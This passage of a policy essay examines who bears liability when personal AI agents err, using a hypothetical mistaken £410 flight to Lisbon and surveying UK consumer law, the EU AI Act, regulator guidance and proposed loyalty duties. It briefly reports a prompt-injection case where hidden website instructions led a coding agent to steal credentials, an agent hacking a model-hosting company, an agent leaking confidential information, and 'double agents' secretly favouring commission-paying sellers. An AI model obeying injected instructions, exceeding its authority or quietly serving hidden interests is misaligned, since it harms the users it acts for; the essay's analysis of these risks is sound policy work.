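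Section 10 lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shop's website, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must tell the other party promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. Someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page can use this rule.

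The section probably wouldn't help the Lisbon user, because it refers to errors by an individual and this error was the AI agent's. A court might treat the mistake as the user's own, but most airlines show a page with the dates and the total before payment, and that page is an opportunity to correct an error. It is odd to count the page as an opportunity when only software saw it. Still, the airline did what the Act requires, and the user chose to have the agent do the reading.

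The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted in 2024, deals with the problem more directly, though it has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system to carry it out. But the other party to the contract cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

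The Lisbon user might satisfy the first half of that test, since they had set a limit of £250. But the airline had no reason to be suspicious of an ordinary fare, so it could keep the money. The result could be different if the order looks wrong to the seller. Desai and Riedl discuss the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's worry that an AI agent asked to order from Domino's might order a thousand pizzas. A branch that receives such an order from a private address ought to question whether the customer intended it.

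Courts may uphold even very strange automated deals. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to undo trades in which software had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the exchange. Because software has no knowledge of its own, the court considered what the programmer had known and intended when writing it, and found no knowledge of a mistake. This test works for software that always responds to the same input in the same way. It is much less informative for an AI agent built on a language model, because the programmers never chose a rule for buying flights to Lisbon, for example.

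### What the provider owes the user

Contract law mostly leaves the user with the airline's bill. Consumer law gives them a better claim, and it is against the provider.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance for businesses on 9 March 2026 and revised it in October. The March version, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies it. A business that breaks consumer law faces a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate consumers. The CMA expects businesses to test an AI agent before they use it, have people check its work, and fix problems quickly.

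Much of the guidance concerns a shop or an airline that uses an AI agent to deal with its customers, such as by answering queries or handling refunds. One example is closer to a personal AI agent: a comparison service that asks people what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the results to match the customer's criteria, and the service to disclose how it ranks them and any links it has with suppliers. If the AI agent keeps including deals that don't match, the business should correct it quickly. A £410 fare for someone who asked for less than £250 is this kind of error, although a single one might not break the law.

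The CMA also published a policy paper with a case study of a personal shopping and finance agent, which can switch providers and make purchases for a consumer. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards it identifies include mandatory confirmation and taking accountability, including liability, for the agent's actions. A provider that adopted both would have asked the Lisbon user before paying, and would have covered the loss if it had failed to ask. But the CMA presents these as ways to reduce risk, which gives the user weaker protection than a right to the £410.

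The user's own claim would rest mainly on the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act requires traders to perform services with reasonable care and skill, and a term that makes the consumer responsible for every mistake may be unfair and therefore not binding. A provider whose AI agent ignored a clear price limit would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The position is less certain for people who use Muse for free, because the Act's rights over digital content generally depend on the consumer having paid. The user could not cancel the flight under the UK's 14-day right to cancel many online purchases, because that right doesn't cover passenger transport.

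Courts have not tested most of this. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS calls the answers on how UK consumer law applies to such agents "uncertain and untested".

### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive matters for AI agents because it expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that a company places on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer must compensate people for damage from a defect even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider whether it keeps learning after its release. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a claim might reach the developer of the underlying model as well as the provider.

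The directive also makes opaque software easier to challenge. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, the court can presume whichever the claimant shows is likely.

All this is of little use to the Lisbon user, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the price of a useless ticket. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A provider could therefore be liable under the directive if its AI agent deleted someone's family photographs, but probably not if the agent spent their savings on flights.

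The starting date may cause some argument because Muse reached the EU two days before the cut-off. If that counts as placing it on the market, the first version falls under the old 1985 directive, which does not mention software. A later update that substantially changes Muse could bring it under the new rules. The UK, which has left the EU, still applies a 1987 Act, which also excludes purely financial loss.

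### The same flight without a price limit

Suppose the user had written only "get me a return flight to Lisbon" and given the AI agent standing permission to buy travel. The airline's position would hardly change, because it never knew about the limit. The main change would be to the claim against the provider.

| Doctrine | With a £250 limit | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The AI agent exceeded its instructions, but the airline can probably still hold the user to the purchase | £410 is probably within the permission, so the user is bound unless the wrong week takes it outside |
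| Contract law | The user owes the airline, which had no reason to suspect a mistake | The same, and the user can hardly call the price unexpected |
| Consumer law | The user has a good argument that the provider lacked reasonable care | The user has to rely on the wrong dates |
| Product liability | No claim for purely financial loss | No claim |

A court could compare the price with the spending limit if there was one. Otherwise, it would have to decide what a careful assistant would have understood, considering whether £410 was a normal fare that week and whether the user usually bought cheap tickets. A careful human assistant might have asked before buying a non-refundable ticket, but the provider would reply that the user had switched off the approval step for just this sort of purchase.

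A complaint about the wrong week is still fairly strong if the right dates were in the user's calendar. It is weak if the only source was an old email the user had never corrected. In Kolt's more extreme example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use or when it has to ask the user. Courts can apply existing law to vague instructions by judging what was reasonable, but they have had few chances to do this for AI agents.

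### What regulators said in 2026

British regulators have repeatedly told companies that the law already applies to AI agents. On 30 October 2026, the four regulators in the DRCF published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. One commentary summed up the DRCF's March foresight paper by saying that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence.

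On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers to set out what they expect of companies that bring personal AI agents to market (DRCF, 2026). KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* reports that companies must meet their obligations before they launch. Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies' engagement had "not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore thinks the government has left a gap too, since nobody senior has published a position on AI agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefit claim can be more serious than a mistaken purchase, and consumer law offers little help with benefit claims.

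Muse's UK launch on 24 November gave the CMA a chance to apply its guidance. Meta had told the regulator of its plans several weeks earlier and, after discussions, changed its terms and conditions "to make them fairer for consumers", according to a CMA (2026) statement that day. The CMA did not specify the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they would help someone with the wrong ticket. It said that terms should not surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong, and that consumers must be able to control easily what an AI agent can access and how much it can do alone. The CMA is still in talks with Meta and has promised to act if it has concerns.

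This is some evidence that existing law is enough, because a regulator with no special powers over AI agents got a very large company to change its contract before the product reached the public. The CMA can also punish companies without going to court first. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA imposed fines of more than £11.8 million and ordered redress of more than £2.3 million between April and mid-October 2026. The companies it began investigating in that period included Ryanair, Virgin Atlantic and Trainline, so it is interested in how companies sell travel.

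The sums are small compared with what AI agents could spend. The redress would pay for about 5,600 Lisbon tickets, but if one in a thousand of Muse's 11 million users in the US and Canada lost £410 each, the total would be about £4.5 million.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services, has a stronger set of existing rules. On 24 November it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is addressed to technology companies and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that an AI agent that makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice may need authorisation, even if the business calls itself a technology provider. Authorised firms remain responsible for AI systems they buy from others. They must also follow the Consumer Duty, an existing rule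 that requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities this could create. This could matter to the Lisbon user, because UK payment rules generally require a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise, and it is unclear whether someone who gave an AI agent their card and a £250 limit authorised a payment of £410. Revell (2026) reports in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* that a coalition of global banks warned in September that these agents risk outpacing consumer protections. Banks have an interest in the answer because they may have to refund such payments.

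Regulators can insist that companies obey existing law while also wanting better law. None of these regulators has shown that the existing rules are sufficient, and some of their own plans suggest otherwise. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules in July. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that by October it planned a framework for the identity, delegated authority and accountability of AI agents in finance. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the DRCF had suggested in an April blog post that the challenges were outpacing existing oversight.

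In the US, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson defended existing law more firmly at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said it was not yet time for new laws, but that this might change if product liability and consumer protection law proved insufficient. He also objected to describing AI agents as though they were people, because it could shield companies from liability. He argued that when a person tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

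This is a sensible answer for a company's own AI agent, but for a personal AI agent it doesn't account for who was using the tool. The Lisbon user gave the instruction, but Meta would have built the tool and chosen its default settings. The FTC's power over unfair practices also requires substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, as Ferguson himself had stressed in an earlier case about an AI writing tool. A provider could argue that the user could have avoided the injury by not switching off approvals. The FTC might answer with evidence of thousands of similar purchases, but it would then be acting against a pattern, and its case might never address one user's refund.

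Ferguson's remark that "audit trails tell the real story" may be the most practical part of the speech. An action log showing who authorised a purchase, and with what limit, would settle much of the Lisbon dispute. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need such logs to defend themselves against the FTC. Existing law may be less useful when an AI agent does something nobody told it to do. US hacking law, for example, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer.

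### Whether anyone can discipline an AI agent

Even if the right rules exist, they may not change how an AI agent behaves. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling a human agent, might not work on software that makes decisions people can't interpret and acts at a speed and scale no human agent could match.

A company can pay a travel buyer a bonus for finding cheap fares, review some of the bookings and dismiss the buyer for breaking the rules. An AI agent earns no salary, so bonuses and the threat of dismissal give it no financial incentive. Its user could check every step, but that would defeat most of the purpose of using an agent, and a record of forty searches may not show why it booked the wrong week. By the time the user objects, the agent may have made several other purchases. Kolt concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal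 infrastructure, including ways to make their activity visible and to assign liability.

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Riedl and Desai agree that agency law identifies the right problems, such as limits on authority and conflicts of interest, but they think it is a mistake to impose rules for humans on software. They point out that agency law disciplines human agents by making them liable, which can't work on software in the same way. Engineers have other ways to control software, which Riedl and Desai call "arguably stronger" than legal discipline.

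Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, which is a defined set of requests that one program can send to another. When an AI agent uses a payment company's API, the company's server controls which requests are carried out. If the server stores the user's £250 limit, it will refuse a payment of £410 even if the AI agent misreads the limit, loses it or never receives it. This prevents the AI agent from overspending, whereas a human assistant with a company card could overspend and get into trouble only later.

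Desai and Riedl also reply to Kolt on monitoring. They argue that software can record what it does far more completely than a human agent would, so the user may know more than an employer usually does. They want AI agents to explain their actions beforehand, so that users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so that users can correct them. They add that developers should train AI agents to avoid conflicts of interest, because computer science has so far neglected loyalty.

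The reply is convincing for the price but much less so for the dates. A server can check whether £410 is more than £250, but it can't detect that the user and a friend have moved their trip unless someone has given it the right dates. APIs also help less when an AI agent books through a web browser instead, as OpenAI's Operator does, because the airline's site may receive nothing that it would refuse from a human customer. A card limit would still work there, but it would block only payments that are too high.

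Kolt's point about incentives is weaker against the view that existing law is enough, because that view relies on incentives for companies. A fine of 10% of turnover gives a provider reason to change its AI agent's default settings, even though the fine doesn't deter the agent itself. This only works if someone notices the harm, traces it to the right company and thinks it worth pursuing. The DRCF, as Wiggin quotes it, accepts that greater autonomy and errors that spread between AI agents "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

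Small losses are a particular problem because hardly anyone would sue over them. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A provider whose AI agent makes a million such purchases may face very few claims. A spending limit on the payment server would prevent many of these purchases at little cost, but none of the doctrines in this section requires a provider to build one before somebody has lost money.

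## The view that agents need safety rules in advance

A law could require every provider to put a spending limit on its payment server before any user loses money. That would be an advance rule, a requirement that a product must meet before or while it is on the market, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Governments regulate medicines, cars and lifts this way. The EU has begun to do the same for AI with its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which entered into force in August 2024. But most of the Act's safety requirements for AI systems don't apply yet, and it is unclear how many AI agents they will cover.

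### Why liability may come too late

In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation. He argued that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator does, but badly when they can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued.

AI agents that make many small mistakes are a clear case of the last problem. Suppose a fault costs 1,000 users £410 each, or £410,000 in total, and one user in 100 makes a claim. The provider pays £4,100. If fixing the fault would have cost £50,000, about an eighth of what the users lost, the provider still saved money by leaving it in place.

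Some people have no practical way to sue. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected them. Even someone who knows that an agent harmed them may not know which company to blame, because the cause may be a combination of the model, the tools and the settings, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out.

Compensation also can't undo every kind of harm. Gardhouse and her co-authors mention a startup whose AI agent sent an outsider confidential information about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology nobody had approved. Even if a court awarded damages, the outsider would still know the information.

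Regulators can also demand information before a product's release, when no one has been injured and so there is no lawsuit. A customer can ask a developer for its test results, but the developer can refuse. Under the AI Act, a developer that expects a model to be powerful enough to trigger extra duties must notify the EU's AI Office while the model is still in training.

Shavell's point about knowledge is a problem for advance rules, though, because regulators have to know what to require, and companies usually know more about their own AI agents than regulators do.

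### How the AI Act sorts an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats the existing definitions as sufficient. The Act defines an "AI system" as software or a machine that has some autonomy and infers from its input what to produce. Its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", must be able to affect the physical or digital world.

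Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had warned that the definition of an AI system may miss agents' autonomous actions. The definition's list of outputs does not include actions, but the words "such as" leave the list open, and an agent acts by generating instructions for its tools. A court would therefore probably accept that a booking agent is an AI system. The Commission describes its thinking as "only preliminary".

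The EU AI Act attaches few duties to ordinary AI systems. It bans certain practices, including harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 providers have generally had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. Its demanding requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, or is itself such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and the justice system. The provider classifies its own system, and national authorities supervise.

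A provider might try to avoid the rules for high-risk AI by writing "not for high-risk use" in its terms. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this difficult. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer isn't enough if the provider's adverts promote the use it excludes. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

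The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use and check the data used to train it. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, ensure that it achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and register it in an EU database. In most cases, the provider checks its own compliance, and no regulator has to approve the system before launch.

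The AI Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model inside an agent. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which means large-scale risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. In the Digital Services Act, the same phrase refers to the effects of very large platforms and search engines. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also consider a model's autonomy and use of tools. The developer of such a model must test it (including by attacking it), reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whether or not an agent built on the model is high-risk.

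### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the Act. Such a developer must always examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

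The Code's rules on testing are its most useful part for agents. A developer must test its model with tools and scaffolding, because a model that answers questions safely may behave differently when it pursues a goal over many steps. The developer then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is too high, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again or hold the model back.

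The developer sends the AI Office a general safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a report on that model's tests and safeguards. It must also assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance.

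Gardhouse and her co-authors counted 24 signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had refused to sign. If the model behind Muse has systemic risk, Meta must therefore show in some other way that it complies with the law. But even full compliance with the Code would do little for the Lisbon user, because none of the four risks it covers is similar to the harm of an expensive ticket.

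### A shopping agent and an agent that screens applicants

The Act treats an agent that only shops very differently from one that helps an employer to choose staff.

| Question | Agent that only shops | Agent that screens job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Is it high-risk? | No, because shopping is not a listed use | Usually yes |
| What must the provider do? | Avoid banned practices and make clear that people are dealing with AI | The same, plus all the high-risk duties |
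| What must the person or business using it do? | Nothing, if the user is a consumer | Assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants about it |
| What can an affected person do? | Complain to a national authority | Complain, and ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision |
| Does the model have its own rules? | Yes, and stricter ones if it has systemic risk | The same |

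An employer can't avoid the high-risk category by having a manager make the final choice. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, notes that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that human oversight is one of the duties for a high-risk system, so it can't also exempt the system from those duties.

Many consumer agents don't fit either column, because they can do many kinds of tasks. If the provider of an agent like Muse advertised it for every kind of task and didn't exclude hiring or credit checks, the draft guidelines could make the whole agent high-risk, even when it books a flight. The Lisbon user would then get extra protection because the same software could rank CVs. Most providers will probably avoid this by clearly excluding the listed uses.

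A small business can legally become an agent's provider, with all the high-risk duties, by changing the agent's purpose. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, gives the example of a company that connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. A café owner who asks a general agent to sort 40 applications is unlikely to know about this rule.

The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help such a business, for instance by sharing technical documents and known failures. But this duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, so the café owner could not count on help from a provider that had done so.

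### What applies now

The high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

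An employer can therefore use a screening agent for another year without meeting the Act's high-risk duties, although discrimination and data protection law still apply. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. That exemption may not last long for agents, since providers update them often.

The rules for models are further along. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to the most advanced models. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. It also reported that the new powers came days after a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the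 companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A private victim would have had to sue to get such answers.

### Project Vend and the limits of accuracy

In June 2025 Anthropic published the results of Project Vend, in which its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and took requests from staff. According to Anthropic, the business began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It once promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

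Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second AI agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. An agent that runs a small shop isn't high-risk, but it shows why accuracy is hard to define for agents. An accuracy test compares each output with a correct answer. Giving one customer 25% off is not an error, so a test that examined sales one at a time might pass every discount. Someone would have to add up several weeks of sales to see the loss.

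Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a shop the odds may be worse, because customers who get one discount come back and ask for another.

Gardhouse and colleagues think that robustness, or stable behaviour in changing conditions, is a better measure than accuracy. But they find that the Act's examples mostly address technical faults, for instance with a backup that takes over when a component fails, and Claude's shop had no broken component. They also doubt that Article 9, which requires providers to manage risks continuously, would catch failures that nobody foresaw.

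They may be too pessimistic about Article 9. Anthropic could hardly have predicted the live fish, but ordering software that refused to sell below cost would have prevented the loss on the cubes. A provider that took continuous risk management seriously would have added such a check after the first month. The second trial raises a harder objection, because good results in one office didn't predict what happened in another, and a test before release would have had the same weakness.

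### Misuse, privacy, fairness and oversight

The same paper examines four other problems, and in each the Act works better for a system with one fixed task than for an agent. Criminals can use an agent to attack others, or hijack someone else's. In one case, attackers hid instructions on a website that made Google's coding agent, Antigravity, steal login details and code. Filters can block a single harmful request fairly well, but they work less well when an attacker splits the task into steps that each look harmless. The Code of Practice has detailed measures against misuse, but the Act requires much less of the businesses that deploy agents.

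An agent may reveal private information in the wrong setting. An agent that books a medical appointment may need to share the user's medical history with the clinic, but it shouldn't mention their debts. The AI Act leaves most privacy protection to EU data protection law, and supports that law with assessments before a system goes into use. Such an assessment is hard to write for an agent, because nobody knows in advance which data it will use for which task.

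An agent that manages hiring could also repeat old discrimination at every stage. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs mentioning women's activities. The Act makes providers of high-risk systems check their data for bias, but most private employers don't have to carry out its separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The paper also raises the concern that people with money and digital skills may unfairly get most of the benefit from agents, which the Act addresses mainly through encouragement.

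Human oversight is the hardest of these problems because people use agents partly to avoid supervising them. Under Article 14, people must be able to understand a high-risk system, override it and stop it "in a safe state". Stopping the Lisbon agent after it had paid would not recover the £410. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that providers must design oversight measures but deployers aren't clearly obliged to use them. This seems somewhat overstated, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions and appoint competent overseers. If the instructions were detailed, for example requiring an approval step for rejections, a deployer could not easily ignore the oversight measures.

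### A fixed product, many firms and occasional checks

Gardhouse and colleagues trace these difficulties to three structural faults in the Act. One is that the Act regulates models and systems as fixed products. An agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions people give it after release, but a new permission doesn't change the agent's classification unless its purpose changes too. Classification is difficult even for conventional AI. In an earlier study, experts examined 106 uses of AI and couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

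Another fault is that the Act divides responsibility among many firms. The model's developer has the most technical knowledge, while the provider and deployer know more about how people use the agent. Each needs information from the others, but the Act doesn't always make them share enough. Companies that supply an agent's tools may be neither developers nor providers under the Act, so their obligations depend mostly on contracts. The problem is smaller for Muse because Meta is both developer and provider. In such cases, the AI Office supervises the agent as well as the model.

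The authors also complain that regulators see agents only intermittently. Much of the reporting happens around release, although the most serious problems may appear months later. Providers have to report serious incidents, but only once they can establish a link between the incident and their system. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, several campaign groups objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and called for the capacity to verify them.

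Verification needs staff, a problem that better drafting of the rules won't solve. In late 2025 the AI Office had 125 staff for all its work, while METR, an organisation that mostly tests what advanced models can do as agents, employed 30. METR offered technical staff between $200,000 and $340,000 a year, and the AI Office offered between $52,000 and $109,000.

These strong criticisms of the AI Act don't show that liability would work better. A court would find it just as hard to trace a mistake through several companies, and would start later. No one has yet seen how the high-risk duties work in practice. The same critics want regulators to watch agents continuously and pay more attention to tools and permissions, which would still be regulation in advance.

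### Singapore and China

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and data before deploying it, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and help users use it responsibly. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

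This advice fits the Lisbon case better than most of the AI Act does. It applies to an agent that buys tickets as much as to one that screens applicants, so nobody has to classify the agent first. A provider that followed it would ask before buying a non-refundable ticket. However, a provider can ignore the framework without paying a fine, although it remains responsible under Singapore's general law.

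China has binding requirements that apply before launch, but the main ones concern content. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if their public service could shape opinion or mobilise people. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. A consumer agent that writes messages and answers questions could come under both sets of rules, but neither determines when the agent may spend its user's money.

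### Whether advance rules freeze the technology

Critics of advance rules argue that legislators can't write good requirements for a technology that changes every few months. The AI Act's history supports this argument. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added the rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. They then had to postpone the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that designs its agent around an outdated standard may spend money on compliance without making anyone safer.

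Advance rules can also favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever the size of the business. If an assessment costs £200,000, a provider with 11 million users pays about 2p per user, and a startup with 10,000 users pays £20. The AI Act is also only one of the laws a provider has to consider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists duties under laws on data protection, cybersecurity, digital services, data sharing and product liability, as well as rules for particular sectors.

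Supporters reply that a law can be binding without being rigid. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it without a new Act, so it could add agents that make large payments if they met the legal conditions. The Code of Practice refers to the "state of the art" instead of prescribing particular tests. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) propose something similar for the UK, where a flexible regulator would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI.

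Small firms avoid the cost of the strictest duties for models, which fall on developers that can afford enormous training runs. The 2026 amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized businesses, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Exempting small firms altogether would be riskier. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that new laws in California and New York, which concentrate on large developers, could miss highly capable agents from smaller ones.

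However, the more a flexible rule relies on words such as "appropriate", the more the provider decides what it means. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the relevant technical standard sets no minimum level of accuracy, and that the Code lists safeguards for agents without requiring any particular one. A precise rule is easier to enforce and gives companies less control, but it may become outdated sooner than a vague one.

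This choice is easier for some rules than for others. A rule that specifies how to test a language model will probably need rewriting within a few years. But a rule requiring a payment server to enforce the user's spending limit doesn't depend on the model, and a small provider could buy the feature from a payment company.

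## The view that agents must be loyal to their users

A £250 spending limit on the payment server would stop an AI agent from paying £410 for a flight to Lisbon. But the agent could still buy a £240 ticket instead of an equally good £190 one because the seller of the £240 ticket pays the agent's provider a commission. The user would probably never complain, since the ticket would be for the right week and under the limit.

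Some lawyers, researchers and politicians therefore want providers to owe users a duty of loyalty, which would legally require them to put users' interests before their own. Lawyers owe their clients such a duty. Two law professors proposed something similar for social media ten years ago, and a bill in the US Senate would apply such a duty to AI agents.

### How an agent could serve its supplier

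In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) discuss the risk of "double agents", AI agents that appear to work for the user but quietly give priority to someone else. They call the hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals", which could be the provider, the model's developer or an advertiser.

Commissions are the simplest case. Suppose the AI agent uses a flight-search tool, and the provider has written the tool to rank fares like this:

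score = −price + w × commission

The £190 fare pays no commission, and the £240 fare pays £12. If w is 0, the fares score −190 and −240, so the agent picks the cheaper one. If w is 5, the more expensive fare scores −240 + (5 × 12) = −180, so the agent picks it instead. The user pays £50 more so that the provider can earn £12. Across a million such bookings, users would lose £50 million and the provider would gain £12 million. These numbers are invented, but any company that, like Meta, is looking at commerce as a source of revenue has this incentive.

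Paid placement could have a similar effect. An airline might pay to appear first in the results the agent reads, much as shops pay for the top of a search page. Defaults are harder to notice. The agent might begin every search at one travel site, or accept the insurance and seat reservation that the site has already ticked. None of this requires the language model to deceive anyone, since it may accurately summarize a list that the provider has already skewed.

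Platforms can bias feeds too, but *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that this usually has little effect on any one person. Recommender systems make statistical guesses about large groups, and very few people click on a targeted advert. A platform's AI agent could learn about one person from years of requests across many services, and influence that person much more precisely. This influence would also be harder to detect, because people who delegate their shopping check less for themselves.

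### From information fiduciaries to independent agents

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, must by law act in another person's interests. In 2016 the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that large online companies become "information fiduciaries". One of their examples was a maps app that recommends a route past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid for it. As Goodman (2026) recounts in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the companies would have had to keep personal data secure, avoid using it to abuse people's trust, and share it only with others who accepted similar rules.

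Congress never enacted the idea. The Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz introduced in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality.

Comparing a social media company to a lawyer was always somewhat strained, because people don't ask Facebook to represent them, and a feed has to serve advertisers and the people who post as well as the person reading. The comparison works better for the provider of a personal AI agent, which invites people to give the agent access to their email and payment card so that it can act for them.

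Kapoor and his co-authors distinguish "platform agents" from "agent advocates". A platform agent belongs to a company that runs, or hopes to run, a marketplace, search engine or social network, and it follows that company's business interests. An agent advocate represents only its user. They describe today's platforms as go-betweens that deal with both sides of a transaction and extract value from it, whereas a lawyer should represent one side. They expect platform agents to be the default because the large platforms already have the users and the data, and can buy smaller rivals.

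They want agent advocates to run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user can see and control what the agent does. A platform's promise to be loyal would not satisfy them. They also call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, shared technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking rival agents.

Encryption alone would not make an agent loyal. Meta has promised a confidential version of Muse that would prevent the company from reading a user's data. But Meta would still write the software, so it could factor commissions into how Muse ranks fares.

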